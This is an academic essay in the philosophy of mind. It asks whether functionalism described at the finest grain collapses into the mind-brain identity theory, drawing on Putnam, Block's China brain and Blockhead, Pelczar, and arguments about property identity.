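# Whether maximally fine-grained functionalism collapses into the mind-brain identity theory

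## Functionalism, the identity theory and the idea of grain

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role. A state is a pain, for example, because of what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the creature's other mental states. What the state is made of doesn't matter as long as it plays that role. The mind-brain identity theory, which is slightly older, holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as lightning is a kind of electric discharge. The two views seem to conflict, because a functionalist can allow that a Martian with no neurons feels pain, while an identity theorist seems bound to deny it.

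A causal role can be described in more or less detail, and the amount of detail is the description's grain. "Injury leads to avoidance" is a coarse-grained description, and a list of every ion that crosses every membrane between the injury and the avoidance is a much finer one. With a coarse grain, a great many systems qualify as having minds, perhaps including some that plainly have none. If the grain is fine enough, perhaps only brains qualify, and it is no longer obvious what the functionalist and the identity theorist disagree about. Judging whether the disagreement disappears requires a fairly careful statement of both views and an exact notion of grain.

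### The identity theory

The modern identity theory goes back to two short papers of the 1950s. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, Place defended the claim that consciousness is a brain process as a "reasonable scientific hypothesis". Many philosophers thought that logic alone ruled it out, because a person can describe her headache without knowing anything about her brain. Place replied that they had confused two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, whereas "his table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table happens to be made of, which someone has to look to find out. A cloud is a mass of droplets in this second sense, even though "cloud" doesn't mean "mass of droplets".

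That leaves the problem of distinguishing an identity from a mere correlation. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon but are not identical to them. Place answered that we identify two things when the scientific account of one explains the ordinary observations of the other. We identify lightning with an electric discharge because the discharge produces exactly the visual stimulation that leads people to report lightning. Likewise, we would identify a sensation with a brain process if the process explained what the subject reports when introspecting.

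Smart (1959) adopted the thesis in *Sensations and Brain Processes* and insisted that he meant identity in the strict sense in which 7 is the smallest prime greater than 5. His main motive was simplicity. If sensations only accompanied brain processes, they would be something extra, and special laws would have to tie them to arrangements of billions of neurons. Smart found such laws unbelievable and admitted that this part of his case was "largely a confession of faith".

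The thesis concerns types, as distinct from tokens. The string 1 1 2, for example, contains three tokens of two types of numeral. According to the type identity theory, pain as a type is some type of brain state. Token physicalism is the much weaker claim that each particular pain is some physical event, possibly of a different type each time. Most functionalists accept this weaker claim. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) presents the dispute as one about what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Identity theorists answer that it is a physical property, and functionalists that it is a functional one.

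### Putnam's objection

Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) contains the best-known argument against the type identity theory. Putnam argues that a "brain-state theorist" can be right only if there is a physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may have a brain capable of it. If there is life elsewhere that feels pain, the laws of nature must guarantee that it has the same state too. The theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses.

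Putnam allowed that parallel evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical correlate of pain wherever pain occurs, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved into nearly identical structures from different kinds of cells. But he thought this a very ambitious hypothesis. He also foresaw that an identity theorist could join the octopus's state and the mammal's with an "or" and call the result a single physical state, and he dismissed this as ad hoc.

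The argument has one strand about the animals that actually exist and another about what is possible, where the identity theorist must meet a stricter requirement. To use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, if having a mass of 1 kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, then nothing could have one without the other. By the same reasoning, if pain were one type of brain state, no possible creature could feel pain without being in that state. So the argument needs only multiple realizability, the claim that one kind of mental state *can* have physically different realizers, whether or not it actually does.

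The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* includes in its definition the condition that the realizers be "relevantly" different, as the human hippocampus and the mushroom bodies of a bee's brain plausibly are if both store memories. The qualification matters because any two human brains differ in some physical respect, and nobody regards that alone as a refutation of the identity theory.

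David Lewis, a philosopher who combined functionalism with the identity theory, replied to Putnam that identities between mental and physical states hold relative to a kind of creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports his comparison with a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" sound inconsistent until one adds "per week", "this week" and "last week". Similarly, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks. This removes the contradiction, but Block objects that it sidesteps the question of what human pain and mollusk pain share that makes both of them pain. His objection seems right, at least against anyone who hoped the identity theory would supply a general answer.

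### The functionalist alternative

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described such states using a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the system is in this state and receives this input, it will give that output and go into that next state". He allowed the transitions to be probabilistic and took the inputs and outputs to be those of sense organs and muscles. The table specifies the internal states only by their relations to one another and to the inputs and outputs, not by what they consist of.

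On this hypothesis, an organism can feel pain if it has the right sort of machine table, and it is in pain when certain of its inputs occur. Putnam added that no part of the organism may have such a table on its own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain. He tentatively suggested that the right sort of table would have to include something like a ranking of preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

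The proposal left the matter of grain almost entirely open, and Putnam was partly aware of this. He noted that one physical system can realize many machine tables at once, so he defined a system's functional organization only relative to a chosen description. Merely having a machine table doesn't distinguish a system either, because everything has one under some description. When he argued that different species plausibly share the organization for hunger or thirst, he required only that their states have similar transition probabilities "within wide and ill-defined limits", and the question of grain is, in effect, how wide those limits should be.

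A state in Putnam's tables is the state of the whole system at a time, which is awkward for a creature that is in pain and thinking about lunch. Later functionalists mostly followed Lewis in using a different device, the Ramsey sentence, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. One takes a psychological theory, replaces each mental term with a variable, and claims that there are states that stand in the relations the theory describes. Block illustrates it with a deliberately silly theory: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. The resulting definition is:

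*y* has pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pin pricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *y* has *x*₁.

No mental words remain on the right-hand side. A serious version would use a far longer theory, drawn from common sense or scientific psychology, and the length and precision of that theory would determine the grain.

### Role and realizer

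Given the definition, the word "pain" might name either the role, which is the causal job of being brought about by pin pricks and so on, or the realizer, which is the physical state that does that job in a given creature. Philosophers' usual example of the human realizer is the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber, and the point holds even if the neurology is wrong.

Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state or other that plays a certain functional role, while realizer functionalists identify it with whatever state plays that role. Block compares pain to a carburetor. Being a carburetor means playing the role of mixing gasoline and air and sending the mixture to the ignition chamber. The object under the hood that plays this role may be of one type in a Mercedes and another in a Ford.

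Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the realizer reading to argue for the identity theory. By the meaning of the word, pain is whatever occupies a certain causal role. Scientists find that a certain neural state occupies that role in us. So pain, in us, is that neural state. Putnam and his allies used functionalism to argue against the identity theory, because they identified pain with the role, which very different physical states can fill. Block thinks the two camps are closer than they look. Lewis accepted that *having pain* is the property of having a state with the right role, so even he gave a functional account of what all pains have in common.

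Each reading faces an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) notes that if my C-fibers firing is enough to explain why I wince, the higher-level role property appears to have nothing left to cause, which is a reason to prefer the realizer. But if pain is the realizer, then two creatures whose states do exactly the same job in different material are not literally in the same state, and most functionalists wanted to say that they are. The choice matters here because a realizer functionalist already accepts an identity theory about human pain, so only the role functionalist stands to lose something if functionalism turns into the identity theory. From here on, "functionalism" without a qualifier means role functionalism.

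The distinction between role and realizer is also less absolute than the carburetor example suggests. William Lycan, another functionalist, pointed out that a realizer under one description may be a role under a more detailed one. C-fiber firing fills the pain role, but firing is itself a role, which sodium and potassium ions fill by crossing the fiber's membrane. Ions can also be described by what they do. The idea of a functional description doesn't determine the level of detail at which to stop.

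A functionalist who specifies mental roles at the wrong level of detail may commit one of two faults. Liberalism is counting systems without minds as having them. The standard example is a national economy that happens to satisfy a loose psychological theory. This is one of the cases Block uses in *Troubles with Functionalism* to argue that functionalism inherits the troubles its defenders find in behaviorism and physicalism. Chauvinism is denying minds to systems that have them, on the grounds that they are built differently from us. Putnam in effect makes this charge against the identity theory with his octopus example, and a functionalist who includes too much human detail in the role is open to the same charge.

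### Grain, made exact

Levels of detail can be defined mathematically. Let *S* be the set of all detailed states a system can be in. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map *g* from *S* to a smaller set of classes. When *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′), the states *s* and *s*′ belong to the same class, and a description at the grain of *g* leaves out any difference between them. Physicists coarse-grain when they group all the arrangements of molecules that give a gas the same temperature and pressure.

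One grain *refines* another when it draws every distinction the other draws, and possibly more. In symbols, *f* refines *g* if *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′) always implies *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′). Equivalently, there is a map *h* from the classes of *f* to the classes of *g* such that *g*(*s*) = *h*(*f*(*s*)). Grouping classes of the finer description gives the coarser one.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, describes both computers and brains using a chain of maps that group detailed states into broader classes. A map *g* groups physical implementations by the algorithm they carry out, so a laptop and a person with index cards may fall into one class. A coarser map *h* groups algorithms by the function they compute, so all the ways of sorting a list fall into one class. Chandaria and colleagues observe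 that any map that puts many detailed states into one class gives multiple realizability in a modest sense, because each of those states realizes the class. It doesn't follow that *every* material could realize it, or that the grouping preserves minds in particular.

In *What Is Functionalism*, a later essay with the same title as the one above, Block introduces functional states with a parity detector, a two-state device that reads a string of 1s and 0s and indicates whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the "even" state, an input of 1 makes it output "Odd" and switch to the "odd" state. In the "odd" state, a 1 makes it output "Even" and switch back. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the device outputs the current parity.

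The simplest way to build one is with a single switch, down for even and up for odd, which each 1 flips. Now consider a more cautious design with three switches. At every step the circuit finds the position that at least two of the three switches share, reverses it if the input is 1, and sets all three switches to the result. Write 0 for down and 1 for up. The device has eight detailed states, from 000 to 111, and the majority vote sorts them into two classes:

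- even: 000, 001, 010, 100
- odd: 111, 110, 101, 011

This sorting is a coarse-graining *g*, with four detailed states in each class. At the grain of "odd or even", the one-switch and three-switch detectors have the same functional organization, with the same two states, the same transitions and the same outputs.

The two detectors differ at the grain of switches. In normal running the three-switch detector is always in state 000 or 111, so the difference lies in what *would* happen if something disturbed it. If a jolt flips one switch and turns 111 into 110, the majority is still up, and at the next step the circuit sets all three switches to the same position again. A jolt that flips the switch in the one-switch detector makes its answers wrong from then on. A functional organization is a pattern of causal dependence, so it includes facts about what would happen as much as facts about what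 does happen.

Not every grouping of the eight states yields a functional organization. A grouping does so only if the current class and the input determine the next class, as they do under the majority vote. If we instead sort the states by the position of the left-hand switch alone, 100 and 111 are in the same class. On an input of 0, the vote takes 100 to 000 and leaves 111 unchanged, so their successors are in different classes, and this grouping has no machine table of its own. The example also shows that groupings can't all be ranked from finer to coarser, since neither the left-hand-switch grouping nor the majority grouping refines the other.

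An engineer could build the three-switch detector twice, once from relays and once from transistors. In a relay, current through a coil pulls a metal arm onto a contact. In a transistor, a voltage controls the flow of charge through a piece of semiconductor, without a moving arm. The two versions are the same at the grain of switches, with eight states and identical transitions between them, but they differ at the grain of electrons.

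| Description | One switch | Three relays | Three transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | fits | fits | fits |
| Three switches with a majority vote | does not fit | fits | fits |
| The electrons of the transistor version | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

Refining a description can shrink the class of systems that satisfy it, as happens from row to row in the example, but can never admit a new system. Suppose that a fine machine table refines a coarse one, so that some map *h* takes the fine states to the coarse states and preserves the transitions, inputs and outputs. Then any system that satisfies the fine table also satisfies the coarse one, since its states can be grouped by *h*. The converse can fail, as it does for the one-switch detector. If every system in the class already has the added detail, the class stays the same. Likewise, adding a clause to a theory can exclude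 creatures that satisfied its Ramsey sentence but cannot let any in.

Adding detail can therefore correct liberalism but never chauvinism, and removing detail can correct chauvinism but never liberalism. There may be no grain that avoids both. Nothing in the mathematics makes one row of the table preferable, since all three descriptions are true of the transistor device. We can say that the top row is the one that matters for being a parity detector only because we decided in advance what a parity detector is for.

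If pain is a functional state, there should be some grain at which two systems must match to share it. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest one that still keeps every distinction relevant to consciousness. Theorists disagree widely about where that level lies, and so about which physical differences between two systems have no effect on what either feels. If every physical difference has an effect, it is unclear whether anything except a brain would still satisfy the functional description.

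## What a coarse description lets in

Behaviorists held that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists objected that this was too liberal, because a system could have the right dispositions without the internal states that make up a mind, so they added a requirement about those states. Block argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that this requirement makes less difference than it seems to. Functionalists define the internal states purely by their relations, so only the inputs and outputs in the description are definite. He concluded that functionalism is also too liberal, and that any version strict enough to avoid this, such as one that takes its roles from the scientific psychology of humans, is chauvinist.

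### Little men and the nation of China

Block's first example is a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Inside, signals from the sense organs turn on lights, buttons work the nerves that lead to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state of a machine table that describes you. A crowd of little men works the controls, each responsible for one square of the table, which is one combination of a state and an input. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men realize your machine table, though none of them needs to understand what the body is doing.

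Block's second version is more likely to be nomologically possible, meaning possible given the actual laws of nature. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one of the little men's jobs. Satellites display the state letter to everyone, and for an hour the population runs an artificial body by radio. An hour is enough because the facts about what the system would do in each state hold for as long as the people are ready to act. One objection is that the population would be too slow. Block replies that we can imagine intelligent creatures whose conversations we would notice only in time-lapse films.

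He uses these cases to build what he calls the Absent Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences). Suppose a functionalist identifies a feeling *Q* with a machine-table state *S*. The population can be in *S*. If there is nothing it is like to be the population, it is then in *S* without having *Q*, so *Q* and *S* are not the same state.

The inference is valid, so the argument's soundness depends on whether the population feels nothing. Block claims only a "prima facie doubt" that it feels anything, and he admits that a lump of gray tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men. We set aside the doubt about brains because we have brains and know that we have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about the population. Its screams and winces are also poor evidence, since its designers built it to copy ours. This puts the burden of proof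 on the functionalist, but it doesn't show that the population is mindless.

Block says that a crowd of perhaps a billion people would be enough, but a billion people with one square each could not run the complete machine table of a device with thirty two-position switches. A complete table needs at least one square for every total state of the system, and a system of *n* such switches has 2ⁿ total states, which is about 1.07 billion when *n* is 30. If a billion squares are enough to describe a person, the description is extremely coarse, and it is not surprising that something mindless might satisfy it.

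### Inputs and outputs

A functionalist also has to say what counts as an input or an output, and Block thinks every answer is either chauvinist or liberal. If inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, nothing without nerves can have a mind. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, the theory excludes intelligent snakes, as well as creatures that communicate by emitting magnetic fields.

The obvious remedy is to drop the physical description and speak only of "output 1", "output 2" and so on. But Block says a rich enough sheik could then gain control of Bolivia's economy and rig it to match his own functional organization. Credits and debits would serve as inputs and outputs, and the internal states could be any economic quantities he chose, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have a mind.

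He also argues that no physical description between these extremes will work. He imagines someone so badly burned that she communicates best through her brain waves, with an exciting thought for a Morse dot and a dull one for a dash. Other people answer by producing bursts of electrical activity in her brain, so her brain is now part of her input and output equipment. If functionalists are right that the brain states of all possible thinkers have no physical description in common, then the inputs and outputs of those thinkers have none either. A long list of descriptions joined by "or" might cover every species that ever exists, but it would leave out the merely possible ones, and functionalists had refused to let identity theorists use such a list.

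Sydney Shoemaker, another functionalist, suggested to Block that a brain with abnormal connections counts as having a mind if it could become part of a normal body without any change to its internal structure. Block found this promising, though he thought that only science, not common sense, could settle what counts as such a change. The suggestion helps with the burned woman but not with Bolivia, since someone with enough equipment could connect the rigged economy to a body too. Describing the internal states more finely doesn't help either, because the difficulty concerns the system's inputs and outputs.

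### Blockhead

The most liberal description mentions only inputs and outputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block asked whether satisfying such a description could be enough for intelligence. He considered the strongest version of the idea, which requires a system to be disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so that it cannot pass just because its questioners are gullible. His counterexample is a machine, which philosophers call a Blockhead, that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply.

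Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a Blockhead that runs a whole human body. Surgeons remove the brain and connect the severed nerves by radio to a computer with an enormous spreadsheet workbook. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the present state of the sense organs in the first column, sends the muscles the signal in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. With only one sheet, the body would always respond to the same stimulus in the same way and could never learn. If the sense organs have *n* possible states, there are *n*ⁱ possible histories after *i* steps. Pelczar notes that the universe doesn't contain the resources to build such a system, but it still tests what we should say about a possible case.

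By design, the workbook has the same input-output dispositions as the brain it replaced. If it is still mindless, something about the internal processing must matter, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. The example doesn't show which internal differences matter. Block insists that many do not, and that Martians whose minds worked on different engineering principles from ours could be just as intelligent as we are.

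A machine table can mention internal states without excluding Blockhead. The parity detector, which reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, could be built as a workbook with one sheet for each string of digits it might have received so far. The sheets can be sorted into two classes by whether their strings contain an odd or even number of 1s. This is a proper coarse-graining because the current class and the next digit always determine the output and the next class. At this grain, the workbook has the same functional organization as a single switch until it runs out of sheets.

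The same construction works for any deterministic table, because each history of inputs leads from the starting state to exactly one later state. Blockhead could therefore satisfy a table of a person's total states, at least for the states that inputs can bring about, and adding more states to the table would not exclude it. To exclude Blockhead, a description has to divide the total state into parts, such as switches or neurons, and require the system to have separate components that correspond to those parts and affect one another in the same way.

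### One person for each neuron

Such a description excludes both Blockhead and the original population of China. But the population can reorganize to work like a device Block considers in a footnote, in which each of a billion little men simulates one of your neurons. Each man would receive signals from the men whose neurons connect to his, and would send a signal whenever his neuron would have fired. This also removes the arithmetical problem, since thirty people can now run thirty switches. A human brain has more neurons than there are people on Earth, so each person in a real population would have to simulate several.

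The reorganized crowd satisfies a neuron-level description because its builders have supplied the added detail. If the functionalist adds the workings of each synapse to the description, the builders can recruit more people to carry them out. Refining the description alone therefore doesn't guarantee that functionalism avoids liberalism.

It is less clear whether the neuron-by-neuron crowd is a case of liberalism. Block reports that intuition "seems to founder" on it, because the crowd would share our psychological mechanisms but would resemble our neurology only very abstractly. If the crowd has a mind, the refinement worked, and the finer description admits only systems with minds. If it has none, the functionalist must keep adding detail until the description includes something that people with radios can't imitate. Block leans toward the second answer for experience, since he tentatively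 suggests that the physiology or chemistry of our information processing determines what we feel.

### Putnam's clause

A functionalist can also exclude the crowd with an explicit condition. Putnam, to rule out swarms of bees, required that nothing capable of feeling pain be made of parts that themselves have the organization that feeling pain requires. Block tries several readings of this condition and finds that none works.

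If the clause applies only when *all* the parts have such an organization, it doesn't exclude the hollow-headed robot, whose mechanical body is a part without a mind. If a *single* such part is enough, the clause implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites don't feel pain. The natural repair is to count only parts that are crucial to the whole's organization. Block objects by imagining a region of space where people far smaller than electrons fly tiny ships that imitate our elementary particles. If you lived there for a few years, eating the local food and breathing the local air, these ships would come to make up most of your body. The chemistry of your synapses would be unchanged. Your organization would then depend on parts with minds, but it is hard to believe that you would have stopped feeling pain.

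Surgery provides a less fanciful case. Observations of patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain suggest that each half has the organization of a sentient being, and people who have lost one half remain sentient. If each half does have that organization, the clause threatens to exclude nearly everyone who has both.

A version of the clause that avoided these counterexamples would still leave most of the problem unsolved. If we replace each little man with a simple relay that does his one job, the clause no longer applies, but the machine table is the same. Anyone who doubted that the robot felt pain because its table was too crude has the same reason to doubt it now. And if the robot does feel pain with relays, it is odd that it should stop feeling pain when a thinking person replaces each relay.

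### Accepting the verdict

Some functionalists accept that these systems have minds. On their view, as Block describes it, if a close friend turned out to have little men in his head, that would be no reason to think him unintelligent, because his actual and potential behavior would be the same. Pelczar defends the most liberal form of this view and applies it to Blockhead.

Pelczar treats the brain as having an input surface, where sensory neurons receive signals from the body, and an output surface, where motor neurons send signals back. A brain's "perimetric properties" are the states of these two surfaces and how the output surface is disposed to respond to the input surface. According to his perimetric functionalism, cognitive properties such as believing, wanting and being intelligent are perimetric properties, and the wiring between the surfaces matters only as a means of producing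 them. The brain keeps these properties even when disconnected from a body, so a paralyzed person can have the same beliefs as you.

Pelczar gives two arguments that our cognitive features are input-output features of the brain. The first is that the immediate causes of our intelligent behavior are our cognitive features, and that these causes are also input-output features of the brain. The second is that natural selection favored brains mainly for their cognitive abilities, but also mainly for how they make bodies respond to circumstances. He argues that internal wiring affects those responses only through the brain's input-output properties, and concludes that the cognitive abilities are input-output properties.

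Pelczar regards the second premise of the first argument as uncontroversial, but it is the weaker one. Input-output properties consist largely of dispositions to produce certain outputs after certain inputs. Block recalls the behaviorist Gilbert Ryle's point that brittleness is merely the fact that something breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. If perimetric dispositions are like brittleness, the wiring that gives rise to them is a better candidate for the cause. Pelczar also concedes, about the evolutionary argument, that cognition might have as much to do with *how* brains perform their main function as with the fact that they perform it. His case therefore depends heavily on showing that nobody has given a good reason to require a particular kind of wiring.

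Pelczar responds better to the next two objections. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is static, because its makers wrote down all its responses in advance. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open depends on what has happened to Blockhead so far, and that you would still have a mind if a demon had written down all your possible responses before you were born. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that intelligence consists in avoiding searches that grow exponentially, which Blockhead plainly fails to do. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals regulate their temperature even though they use more energy to do so than cold-blooded ones, and that Blockhead might likewise think, though very inefficiently.

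Pelczar's view has some strange results. Suppose some inner part of your brain is in one state when you believe a certain thing and in another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches it from the disbelief state to the belief state and at the same moment rewires its connections so that nothing else in the brain changes. According to Pelczar, you still disbelieve it, and if introspection suggests otherwise, it is relying on a state that no longer indicates what you believe. He also seems to have no answer to the Bolivia example. He allows synthetic replacements for neurons as input and output elements, and he gives no reason why economic quantities could not play the same role.

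Pelczar makes a weaker claim about experience. He holds that the laws of nature tie experiences to perimetric properties, but that experiences are not themselves perimetric properties, or physical properties of any kind. In our world, anything with your perimetric properties would have experiences like yours, though under other laws it might have had none. So Blockhead would feel pain, and so would the population of China if it matched your inputs and outputs, but pain would still not be a functional state. In effect, Pelczar accepts the conclusion of the Absent Qualia Argument, that *Q* and *S* are distinct, but rejects Block's reason for it, which was doubt that the population of China would have experiences.

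Pelczar supports the claim by adapting David Chalmers's argument about replacing parts of a brain with silicon. Blocky's brain is just like yours, except that a workbook does the job of his visual cortex. A switch swaps his workbook with your visual cortex. Flipping it doesn't change Blocky's perimetric properties, so if beliefs are perimetric, he still believes that his visual experience is steady. Pelczar thinks that no sane and sober person could believe this if his colors had suddenly inverted or vanished. So Blocky's experience didn't change. Since he now has an ordinary human brain with ordinary visual experience, he must have had the same experience when the workbook was in place.

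Pelczar's step from steady beliefs to steady experience is doubtful, given his view of belief. On that view, Blocky's belief that nothing has changed consists entirely in facts about the surfaces of his brain, and the setup guarantees that those facts stay the same whatever happens to his experience. Blocky would have the belief even if his experience changed, so the belief is no evidence that his experience is steady. Pelczar already allows that the surgeon's rewiring could make you wrong about your own beliefs. He needs a reason why flipping the switch couldn't make Blocky wrong about his own experience. People with ordinary brains notice such changes, but that doesn't show that Blocky would.

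## The argument that maximal detail turns functionalism into the identity theory

A functionalist who refuses to believe that Blockhead or the population of China has a mind can add detail to her description in the hope that neither will satisfy it. If she adds all the detail there is, it is tempting to think that only brains will be left, and that her theory has turned into the one Putnam wanted to replace. The reasoning runs as follows:

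1. To be in a mental state of a given type is to have a certain functional organization, described at some grain, and to be in the corresponding state.
2. Refining the description can exclude systems that satisfied it before, but it can't admit new ones.
3. At the finest grain, the description includes every physical difference that has any effect.
4. So anything that satisfies the finest description is physically like a brain in every causally relevant way.
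5. So the functional type and the physical type coincide.

The argument applies only to a functionalist who chooses the finest grain in premise 1, so it doesn't affect one who has a good reason to choose a coarser grain.

Premise 1 is just functionalism, but its wording needs care. David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, points out that on a strict reading of the usual Ramsey definition, a creature is in pain only if it has a property that plays the pain role in *every* organism. That would rule out multiple realizability at any grain, merely because "some" and "every" are in the wrong order. The definition should require only that the creature have some property that plays the pain role in that creature.

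Premise 2 is the fact about refinement that the parity detectors illustrated. It explains why one might expect only brains to remain at the end, but it doesn't show that only brains will remain, because a class can shrink and still contain very different things, such as the relay and transistor versions of the three-switch detector.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3 and the step from it to 4. At the finest grain, two detailed states belong to the same class only if they would have the same effects in all circumstances. Even a small difference in the mass of one atom counts, because it would slightly alter how the atom moves, so a description at this grain omits almost nothing physical. But it still describes a pattern of effects, and 4 follows only if nothing could have the whole pattern without being physically like a brain. Someone might doubt this because of simulated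 brains, for example.

### Four things "collapse" could mean

Let *F* be the functional state that the functionalist identifies with pain, and *B* the brain state that the identity theorist identifies with it. The claim that functionalism collapses into the identity theory could mean any of these:

- *F* and *B* have the same actual instances.
- *F* and *B* have the same instances in every nomologically possible case.
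- *F* and *B* are the same property.
- Psychology loses its independence from neuroscience.

*F* and *B* could have the same actual instances, even without premises 2 and 3, if brains happen to be the only things in the universe that satisfy even a fairly coarse description. Putnam's conjecture about parallel evolution describes one way this might have happened. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that a functionalist, a behaviorist and an identity theorist might all agree about which actual systems have minds, for different reasons.

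Sameness in every nomologically possible case requires premise 3 and the step to 4, since an accidental match is no longer enough. It also requires the converse, that whatever is in *B* is in *F*. The converse is easier to establish if we describe *B* in full physical detail, because under fixed laws two systems in exactly the same physical state have the same chances of behaving in the same ways in the same circumstances. If both directions hold, each functional type corresponds to exactly one physical type. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, observes that type physicalism implies such a one-to-one relation between mental and neural types. But the relation doesn't imply type physicalism, since a dualist could accept it as a law connecting two different things.

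The conclusion that *F* and *B* are the same property requires all five steps and a further premise about what makes properties the same, and none of the steps supplies that premise.

The loss of psychology's independence is a different kind of conclusion. Cognitive psychologists have usually hoped to identify a process, such as the decay of a memory trace, by its role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its chemistry would then matter only insofar as it enables the process to play that role. If the role itself includes every chemical detail, a psychologist can't say what the process is without doing chemistry. This conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Psychologists would need the detail even if a silicon device could also satisfy the finest description, in which case *F* and *B* would not coincide.

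Some philosophers also think psychology could remain autonomous if the identity theory were true. In *Why Functionalism Is a Form of 'Token-Dualism'*, Hemmo and Shenker propose a type identity theory modeled on statistical mechanics and claim that it accounts for the autonomy of the kinds and laws of sciences like psychology. The comparison with physics makes this fairly plausible, since an engineer can work with the temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, even if the temperature is nothing more than a fact about how they move. Cao, meanwhile, denies that functionalists were ever committed to the autonomy of psychology.

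A functionalist who goes to the finest grain gives up part of her view, whichever of these conclusions follows. Mandik (2010), in *Supervenience and neuroscience*, divides functionalism into a positive claim, that causal relations are essential to a mental state, and a negative claim, that certain lower levels of physical organization make no difference. He traces multiple realizability to the negative claim. Once the description includes every level, no level is irrelevant, and only the positive claim survives. The functionalist can still say that a brain state is a pain *because* of what it does, but she has given up the negative claim, which was the source of her conflict with the identity theorist.

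### From coincidence to identity

Properties can be correlated by a law of nature without being identical. Block's example is the Wiedemann-Franz law, which relates a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity. He thinks it would be silly to conclude that they are the same property. In his view, a correlation supports an identity only when the two terms belong to different theories and one theory reduces to the other.

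The functionalist has a more specific reason for denying the identity in the case of pain. David calls the role property, *M*, a second-order property because having it means having some first-order property or other that plays the pain role. Suppose C-fiber firing, *P*, plays that role in us. Then anything in which *P* plays the role has *M*, but something could have *M* without having *P*. David concludes that *M* is not *P*, and adds that the identity of two properties can't depend on which one happens to play a certain role.

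Maximal detail makes the distinction between *M* and *P* harder to see. If the description of the role is so complete that, under the actual laws, only *P* can play it, then nothing nomologically possible has *M* without *P*. But the laws might have been different, and another property *Q* might then have played exactly this role while *P* did something else. A creature with *Q* would then have had *M* without *P*. So *M* and *P* are still distinct properties, even though nothing the actual laws allow has one without the other.

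Shoemaker's causal theory of properties would close this gap. On this theory, the causal powers a property contributes to the things that have it make it the property it is. This contribution usually depends on the thing's other properties. Being knife-shaped, to use his example, gives something the power to cut wood if it is also the right size and made of steel. If Shoemaker is right, *P* could not have done something else under other laws, because a property that did so would not have been *P*. A different property also could not have played *P*'s complete role.

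The causal theory also gives a more direct argument for the identity when combined with a principle of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose views David is discussing. Kim holds that when *P* realizes *M* on some occasion, that instance of *M* has the same causal powers as *P*, or perhaps some of them. A carburetor, for example, can't do anything that the physical device serving as the carburetor doesn't do. To apply this to *M* in general, David thinks one has to add that a property's powers are just those of its possible instances taken together. The argument is then:

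- *M* has some or all of the causal powers of the properties that realize it.
- At the finest grain, *P* is the only realizer, and the role includes everything *P* can do, so *M* has *all* of *P*'s powers.
- Properties with the same causal powers are the same property.
- So *M* is *P*.

The argument depends on maximal detail. If the role were coarser, *M* would have only the powers that its various realizers share, while *P* would have more, so the causal theory would count them as different properties. A functionalist can therefore accept Shoemaker's theory and remain a functionalist, as Shoemaker did, as long as she doesn't specify the role in maximal detail.

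The causal theory is controversial. David Lewis thought that the same property could play different roles under different laws, and someone who agrees can accept every step up to 5 and still say that *M* and *P* are two properties. A property's role can also include more than its causal powers. In *Nomic-Role Nonreductionism*, Endicott (2007) suggests identifying mental properties by their total place in the laws of nature, including the laws about what realizes them. If it is part of pain's role that certain neural states realize it, those neural states presumably don't have that role themselves. So adding detail to a mental property's role doesn't always make it match its realizer's role more closely.

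### Lycan's point about neurons

If properties are nothing more than causal powers, we could as easily say that the identity theory has turned into functionalism as the reverse. Lycan reached a similar conclusion without relying on any theory of properties. In *Form, function and feel* (1981), he remarked that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". We call a cell a neuron largely because it receives signals from other cells and, in the right conditions, sends its own. An identity theorist who says that pain is the firing of certain neurons is therefore saying that pain consists of certain cells doing certain jobs. On this view the identity theory is a version of functionalism that places mental states at a low level of description, and identity theorists disagree with other functionalists only about which level is right.

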